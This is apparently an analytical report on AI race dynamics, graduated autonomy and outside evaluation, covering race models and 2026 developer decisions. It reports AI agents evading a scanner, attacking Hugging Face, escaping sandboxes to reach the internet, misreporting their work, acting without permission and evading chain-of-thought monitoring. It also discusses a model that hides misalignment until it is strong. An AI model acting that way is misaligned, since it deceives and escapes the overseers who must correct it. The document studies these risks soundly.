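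The most serious objection to learning from failure is that some failures might leave nobody alive to study them. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that researchers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Engineers usually improve a technology by watching it fail and trying again. Yudkowsky argues that they would not get a second attempt with such a system, and that methods that worked on weaker systems might stop working on it.

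Defenders of gradual exposure reply that if developers widen a model's autonomy slowly, they should see many smaller failures before the critical attempt and can use them to improve both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI makes a version of this argument from its experience with the long-horizon model, whose early failures it could still fix.

The two sides can agree that some failures would be permanent, but they disagree about whether earlier failures provide enough information to prevent them. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and at each step there is a 20% chance that the flaw causes a small, visible failure. With three steps before the one where a failure would be permanent, Calder has about a 49% chance of a warning. With ten steps, the chance is about 89%. Taking more, smaller steps helps, as long as Calder waits long enough at each one for failures to appear and then repairs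 the flaw rather than its most obvious symptom.

But if the model recognises that it is still too weak to succeed, and behaves well until it is strong enough, the chance of a warning at each step could be close to zero. Ten steps would then help no more than three. A clean record would not distinguish this model from an aligned one, just as passing a test that it recognises as a test would not.

Today's models don't seem to be this patient. OpenAI's long-horizon model openly explained that it was getting round the scanner, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their deceptions in writing. Defenders of gradual exposure expect smaller failures like these. But these models didn't hide what they were doing, so their failures are weaker evidence about more capable models that might.

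Yudkowsky's argument also depends on more than the possibility of a serious failure. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that separate evidence is needed for the initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it and the loss of any chance to recover. A developer can try to block any of these. But if a step could plausibly lead to permanent harm, the third premise of the argument for graduated autonomy is false for that step, and Calder would need a stronger reason to go ahead than the model's good behaviour so far.

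### Whether recent steps followed evidence or demand

Developers may give a model more autonomy because they have evidence that doing so is safe, or because they and their customers want more work from it. Often they have both reasons.

OpenAI based its decision to restore access to its long-horizon model mainly on evidence. It first replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, though OpenAI gives no figure. OpenAI had built them in response to these same failures, so the replay is weaker evidence that they would catch new ones.

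OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity. In one case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran. This was harmless only by luck, and Calder would be wise to count such a case as a serious near miss. OpenAI also says it has since tuned the safeguards to interrupt staff less often, while trying not to weaken them. That response to demand was probably unavoidable, since staff will look for ways round a monitor that keeps interrupting them.

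OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents were running in a test, where the company's monitoring had gaps. Its caution about employees' ordinary use of the model had not protected it from the risks of testing. A staged plan covers a model's risks only if it includes research and testing as well as ordinary work by employees.

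In 2026, developers staged public releases in response to evidence of danger. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI later limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. These restrictions give defenders time to repair their systems. But a clean record among vetted users is poor evidence that wider access would be safe, because the developer chose those users for being unlikely to attack anyone.

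Users of Claude Code have been extending its autonomy themselves. Anthropic's study of autonomy in practice found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause.

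Anthropic describes this as a gradual accumulation of trust. It adds that experienced users interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests they are still watching. This is plausible, but users who had bad experiences may have left before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the remaining users look more trusting. Fatigue could also explain part of the increase. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands (direct instructions to the computer).

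Independent data are a little less reassuring about the agent's own caution. Anthropic found that Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (2026) found the opposite in a different collection of Claude Code sessions, where Claude asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. A developer that relies on the agent to recognise when it needs help should check this on the kind of work it plans to hand over.

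Both evidence and demand supported Anthropic's change to auto mode in August 2026. In addition to the experiment with testers, Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code submissions. Since 25% of interactive sessions already started with permission checks turned off, the realistic alternative for many users was no review at all. Auto mode was probably an improvement for them.

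In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps. It said it had used its findings to strengthen the feature across its products, but the safety figures it published were specific to Claude Code. The company was therefore relying on the second premise, that the next setting is similar enough to the last. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of their code, but a user can't unsend an email that an agent has sent to a customer.

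Autonomy has grown even faster inside Anthropic. According to an index the company published in September 2026, Claude "led" less than 1% of its AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings. The increase followed improvements in ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later. Internal figures also show that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

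These figures are good evidence that Claude became more useful but much weaker evidence that it became safer to leave unsupervised, because a model can succeed at twice as many tasks and still do something harmful on one in 10,000. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in its August risk assessment, Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous systems. Claude's share of the research was rising over the same months, so demand for its work seems to have driven at least part of the increase.

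The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company. Anthropic can relieve it by hiring reviewers, letting models do more of the reviewing, or reviewing less. If it reviews less, it will probably find fewer problems, so the record it uses to justify the next level of autonomy will look better.

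## How competition changes the use of safeguards

Calder loses some of its lead with every extra week of testing and every increase in autonomy it postpones. Whether its managers accept that loss depends partly on how much a week affects the race, which can be a lot or almost nothing.

### How much a week is worth

Competitive pressure is how much a developer's chance of finishing first rises when it puts a little more effort into speed and its rival's effort stays the same. The lower this pressure, the more a developer can slow down to be careful without greatly reducing its chance of winning.

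*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between two countries, uses an S-shaped curve for the chance of winning. A simplified version for Calder, with its lead measured in weeks, is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead/σ))

The number σ (sigma) stands for uncertainty. If it is small, the developer that is ahead almost always wins. If it is large, luck decides much of the outcome. The table shows how one more week of speed would change Calder's chance of winning:

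| Calder's position | Little luck (σ = 2 weeks) | A lot of luck (σ = 20 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks behind | 1.8% → 2.9% | 40.1% → 41.3% |
| Level | 50% → 62.2% | 50% → 51.2% |
| Eight weeks ahead | 98.2% → 98.9% | 59.9% → 61.1% |

When luck plays little part in the race, the pressure is intense if the two companies are level and very weak if either is far ahead. When luck largely decides the outcome, gaining or losing a week matters little, whatever the gap between them.

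The incentive to cut corners also depends on the size of the prize. If finishing first is worth $10 billion more to Calder than finishing second, saving a week is worth about $1.2 billion when the companies are level, but only about $70 million when Calder is eight weeks ahead. Both figures assume that luck has little effect on who finishes first.

Competition can also make products safer. Customers avoid a model that deletes their files or lies about its work, so a developer competing for them has to fix those faults. Competition is most likely to weaken the protections customers don't pay for, such as those against harm to other people.

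### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of how this pressure can turn into risk. In the model, *n* teams race to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

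Two other numbers matter:

- Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ (mu). Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so recklessness can easily decide the race when µ is small, while skill usually decides it when µ is large.
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

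Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

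*s* = µ / (*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. A team with capability *c* chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ (delta). To overtake the leader, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to cut safety and overtake it, so a leader with a small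 lead can maintain very little safety.

For µ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about how capable each team is raises the risk, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a new reason to gamble. This matters for frontier developers, who publish benchmark scores with each release and so know roughly how they compare.

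There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own when µ and *e* are both low. Having no information is never riskier than either.

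These percentages aren't forecasts for real companies. The model has one race with one winner, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell competing products and will keep doing so after either releases a better AI system. The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how safe its choices are, but Calder has only a rough idea of the risk, even after a clean set of tests. If it overestimates its safety, the race will be more dangerous than the model predicts.

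### A close prize and a distant one

Real developers make many decisions over several years and can respond to one another. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies a race with many steps, in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. An unsafe team moves *v* times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability *p* of causing a disaster and losing everything.

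When the final prize is close, it matters much more than anything the teams earn along the way. Two unsafe teams finish *v* times sooner than two safe ones and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*. Safe development is therefore better for both teams if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or:

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

But an unsafe team that meets a safe one doesn't have to share the prize. This makes recklessness so profitable that safe behaviour spreads only if:

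*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, all the teams would do better if everyone were careful, but the unsafe teams take over.

When the prize is far away, starting out careful and then copying a rival's last move keeps many teams careful, even if unsafe work is hard to detect. Han and colleagues conclude that announcing that very powerful AI is near could speed up the race and reduce precautions. Developers have been making such announcements. In September 2026, Greg Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the age of artificial general intelligence had begun, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

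The most recent of these models, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much of the danger comes from competition. It starts from a scenario in which three companies go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule limiting how much of their computing power they put into making models more capable, it takes 69 months and the chance is 4.1%.

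The racing companies go faster because each wants to finish first and each bears only part of the harm it risks. In Gan's model, removing the contest for first place closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The share of the gap due to the contest depends on which of these two causes Gan removes first, and averages 65% over the two orders. That average falls to 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%.

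Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from another group's scenario, then set the competitive pressure in the model so that the companies would race at that speed. The model therefore shows how strong that pressure would have to be for such a race, but it isn't evidence that developers are under that much pressure now.

Gan also finds that if every company immediately published its technical findings, they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none of them could get ahead. This does not contradict what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, because their teams learn only how good their rivals are, while Gan's companies also get their rivals' methods. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would also read the findings.

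### When a safer technique means faster development

In all these models, the danger from a given level of recklessness is fixed. Developers can try to avoid the trade-off by making the technology itself safer, but a race can undo some or all of the improvement.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both states.

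In one example, the two states are only mildly hostile. If the powerful version has a 21% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither state uses it. If safety researchers reduce that chance to 16%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the race becomes more likely to end in disaster than it was before the improvement. This is called risk compensation. Further improvements make the race safer, because neither state has a more dangerous option left to switch to.

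Greater hostility between states makes the race more dangerous overall, but it also makes safety research more likely to help. Hostile states are already willing to deploy the powerful version at higher levels of risk, so making it safer is less likely to change their choice. A small advance in safety therefore seems most likely to backfire when rivals are still holding back because of the danger.

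Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A hostile state that is somewhat behind may gamble, because it can still win but only by cutting corners. If it catches up, it can compete with a version it understands better. A state that is hopelessly behind has no reason to gamble, and its slope on the earlier graph is flat. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people played a simplified two-player AI race, also found that players who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. In that game, unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk, so the result probably doesn't capture how people behave when they are endangering others.

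A simpler case shows how risk compensation works. Suppose Calder's annual risk of a serious accident is *k* times its speed of development, with its current speed counted as 1. A new monitoring technique cuts *k* from 10% to 5%. If Calder keeps its speed, the risk halves to 5%. If it uses the technique to justify developing 1.6 times as fast, the risk is 8%. Above twice the original speed, the risk is higher than it was without the technique.

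Total risk falls only if speed increases by a smaller factor than *k* decreases. At 1.6 times the speed, Calder is still safer than before, and it gets useful products sooner. But its managers can't tell the board that they have halved the risk, because the extra speed has cancelled more than half of the reduction.

The limit can also be lower than double the original speed. Suppose half of the original 10% risk came from misuse and half from misalignment, and the technique halves only the misuse risk. Then *k* falls to 7.5%, and at 1.6 times the original speed Calder's total risk is 12%, which is higher than before even though the technique worked as intended. Calder would have broken even at about 1.33 times its original speed.

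Speed can also raise *k*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. A developer that reaches a given level in one year rather than two knows less about how to control its model.

Safeguards are most likely to lower total risk when something other than worry about danger limits a developer's speed. If a developer is already using every chip it can get, a better monitor makes its work safer without making it much faster. Some safeguards also slow the developer down. Monitoring, for example, uses computing power that could go to other work. A safeguard can also help by revealing danger, if the developer stops when it finds some. The worst case is a developer held back only by worry, because anything that eases the worry will speed it up.

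According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI's Sam Altman indicated in August 2026 that confidence in the safety of more powerful models would increasingly determine how fast development goes. This policy is sensible if the confidence rests on good evidence. But it also makes each new safeguard a reason to speed up, so OpenAI can't assume that better safeguards will always lower its total risk.

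### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can try to resist this pressure with an if-then commitment, which is a promise to add protections or pause if a model reaches a specified level of danger. The commitment works best if the developer keeps it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, but two leading companies have written exceptions for that situation.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, from February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for such a condition is that if a careful company pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead and build the same dangerous technology.

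The framework announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company releases a model with High capability. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

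The argument that a developer's safeguards matter less once a rival has released a model without them is fairly strong for misuse but much weaker for misalignment. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to attack hospitals, OpenAI's refusal to help them prevents less harm than it would have before. But if a rival has released a model that might escape human control, a second such model still adds a danger of its own.

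Both exceptions could allow the kind of race that the models describe. If two developers are level, neither has a significant lead, so a condition like Anthropic's wouldn't require either to stop. Yet competitive pressure is usually strongest when developers are level, and that is when a promise to stop would be most useful. OpenAI's exception could also lead companies to relax their protections one after another, each citing those that had already done so. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

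A defender of the exceptions could reply that an unconditional promise is worth little if the company would break it under pressure. Outsiders might rely on it, and governments might delay rules because they think companies have already bound themselves. With a conditional promise, they at least know what to expect. That helps the public understand the risk but does not reduce it.

### Days instead of weeks

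A developer can keep its formal promises and still give its testers less time. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also describes testers sharing a single connection to a model, with strict usage limits. In September, Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which fits this account.

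Short testing periods are especially inadequate for models that work for days. GPT-6 Astra typically needed more than 42 hours to break into the UK AI Security Institute's practice network. A team with three days to test it could run many attempts at once, but wouldn't have time to study the first full attempt, improve its tools and then complete another.

When a test finds no dangerous ability in a model, the result looks the same on paper whether the test was rushed or thorough, but a rushed test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

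Competition probably isn't the only cause. Larger tests need more computing power, and new ones can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a single unpublished software flaw for a realistic cyber test can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Testers also have an interest in asking for more time. But developers set the release dates, and they could easily give outside testers another two weeks if they were under less pressure to release quickly.

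### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

So far the record fits the theory. OpenAI's own decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 are the best evidence against it, because the company stopped valuable work three times while its rivals continued:

| | What OpenAI stopped | What led to it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have Critical cyber capability | OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
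| September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days and without internet access |
| Late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than GPT-6 Astra in tests of honesty and of staying within its permissions | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

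Each of these measures was substantive. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August it still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold. It moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first. These are the company's own statements, though its rivals' progress suggests that the time it lost was valuable.

The September pause also led to necessary repairs. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, and the agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. This finding doesn't rule out routes that take more effort.

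Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed all the repairs. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

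The cancelled release is different because tests, not an incident, led to the cancellation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model failed tests of honesty, among others. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

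OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for further training, so it was protecting its users from GPT-6.1 Astra while leaving its own systems exposed to that model's successors. Jain drew a similar distinction in a statement quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users.

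### Why it stopped, and why it started again

OpenAI wrote in September that it had promised to slow or stop whenever going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, and that it acted on this promise after the attack on Hugging Face. Part of the August response does look like OpenAI applying an if-then commitment. On 7 August, it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

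But OpenAI had the same framework in early July, when staff found that agents had taken over an internal service during a cyber test, and it resumed the tests two days later. By August its commitments hadn't changed, but its agents had broken into another company and the break-in was public knowledge. Incidents therefore seem to explain the timing of the two pauses better than commitments do.

An incident can change a developer's decision by giving managers new evidence about the danger. The simplest race models leave out this effect because the teams in them already know the risk. An incident also makes carelessness more expensive. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. thezvi reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders approved its safeguards. A company in that position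 might pause even if it cared only about profit.

OpenAI has sometimes acted without a public scandal. For example, it paused staff access to its long-horizon model after seeing failures that its tests had missed. But that was a small, internal use of one model, so pausing it disrupted the company much less than stopping its main training runs would have.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was already behind, so its commercial position explains the decision less than one might expect. If only comfortable leaders could be cautious, OpenAI would have released the model. thezvi judged that Anthropic had "a clear edge" at the high end at the time, and suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its own next top model. Instead, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that autumn, and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon.

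By mid-November, both models had passed GPT-6 Astra on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. Fable 5.2 scored 65, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and GPT-6 Astra about 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). This roughly matches Gan's model, in which rivals slow down only partly when one company holds back alone. Two months is too short to measure how much the rivals slowed, if they slowed at all.

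Commercial reasons may still have favoured the cancellation. Altman called it part of the "normal course" of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model with faults its customers would notice, but weaker evidence that it would hold back an excellent product because of a danger to everyone else.

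GPT-6.2 Astra brought OpenAI back to 62 on the same index, ahead of Google but behind Anthropic. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had strong reasons not to wait, though the date could be a coincidence.

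The delay seems to have brought the model back to about the same level of safety as GPT-6 Astra, but not clearly above it. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a milder form of the dishonesty that had contributed to GPT-6.1 being stopped. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

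GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model to meet OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning that it could significantly speed up the development of its successors. If a developer's alignment results stay the same while its models become more capable and harder to monitor, the total risk is probably rising.

These decisions refute the claim that a competing developer will never stop. OpenAI stopped when it was behind, its rivals had made no matching promise, and investors were watching. But neither pause in the training of its latest models lasted much more than two weeks, and the new Astra arrived less than two months after OpenAI cancelled the old one. That was enough time for engineers to fix the faults they had found. OpenAI has not yet had to choose between releasing a model and spending a year on a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

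## Outside evaluators: access, secrecy and trust

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's pauses comes from OpenAI. Developers usually publish their own safety test results too, and readers have less reason to trust those results when the developer is in a race. A bad result hurts Calder more when its rival is close behind, because Calder may lose first place while it fixes the problem. Calder's staff can influence the result without lying, because they choose the tests, decide when to stop trying to draw out an ability, score the doubtful cases and write the summary.

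Extra care can bias a result if staff apply it only to bad news. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time for both safe and dangerous models. Calder accepts every reassuring result, but repeats the test after an alarming one in case something went wrong, and uses the second result. A safe model then fails 1% of the time instead of 10%, but a dangerous one passes 19% of the time instead of 10%. Each repeat seems like good practice, and a reader who sees only the final result won't know the test was repeated.

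### What an outsider needs

Anthropic has its own list of what outside evaluators need, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They need the expertise to judge a model's abilities and to notice when a test has failed, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned. They need financial and operational independence from the company, and the freedom to publish what they find. They also need access to the model and to information about how the company trained it and how its safeguards work. Evaluators need time as well, and developers have been giving them less of it.

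An evaluator can depend on AI companies without being paid by them. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The companies also choose their reviewers, which worries some of the experts cited in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An evaluator that refuses fees still needs to be invited back, so it might soften a finding even if nobody threatens it.

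Trade secrets make it hard to meet all these requirements at once. To judge how fast a company is improving its models, an evaluator would want to know how much each training method helped, how much computing power each model took and which work staff now hand to AI. Rivals would want the same information, so a company that shows an evaluator more could lose more if the evaluator publishes freely. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though as of mid-October 2026 Anthropic had recently become more open.

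Independence can make this worse, because independent evaluators often work with several companies. AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Checking a developer's argument

Companies can most easily accept a review in which outsiders read their safety argument and judge whether the evidence supports it. In May, METR (2026) published such a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued in that section that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR read the section along with some non-public material and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility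 that AI would greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including results from its own tests. Its review therefore supported Anthropic's conclusion but gave readers less reason to rely on Anthropic's argument. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A review like this depends heavily on what the company chooses to present, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to keep some of its evidence out of the report.

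METR ran its own tests for its Frontier Risk Report, also published in May. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and see non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR then assessed whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose inside an AI company. It gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but they had no editorial control. Examining four competitors together also makes it easier for each to take part, because the others' faults might become public too.

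### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much more access to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when it investigated whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys, headcounts, training compute and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

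METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that the score of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends on which models METR counted and how it analysed them:

| Method | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
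| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The first two rows show why evaluators need access to unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

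The 1.4 figure is harder to interpret. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for why it is lower. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Even 1.4 would mean that one year brings about 17 months of progress at the earlier rate.

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could prove too low if Anthropic automates more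 of its research.

An acceleration of this size would shorten every safety buffer a developer measures in time. If Calder expects a dangerous ability six months after the first warning sign, and progress then becomes 1.9 times as fast, it has a little over three months. Across METR's confidence interval, it has between two and four months. Outside testers would also have less time to study each model before a more capable one replaced it.

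### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions are additive, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in the rate, and without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

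The 80% is a judgement based on evidence that is hard to interpret. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

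The polls and METR's estimate could still both be right. If AI made half of a company's research 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the company would finish all of it in about 54% of the time, or 1.85 times as fast. But a smaller speedup across more of the work could produce the same overall result, and the polls don't show which of the two happened.

Anthropic told METR that AI contributes mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

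thezvi writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, less than a year away. That is a lot to infer from one year of data with such a wide range of estimates. But a developer preparing for danger can't simply plan for the slow end of the range. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, seems to have this about right: the evidence has serious limits, and the central finding is significant anyway.

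### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

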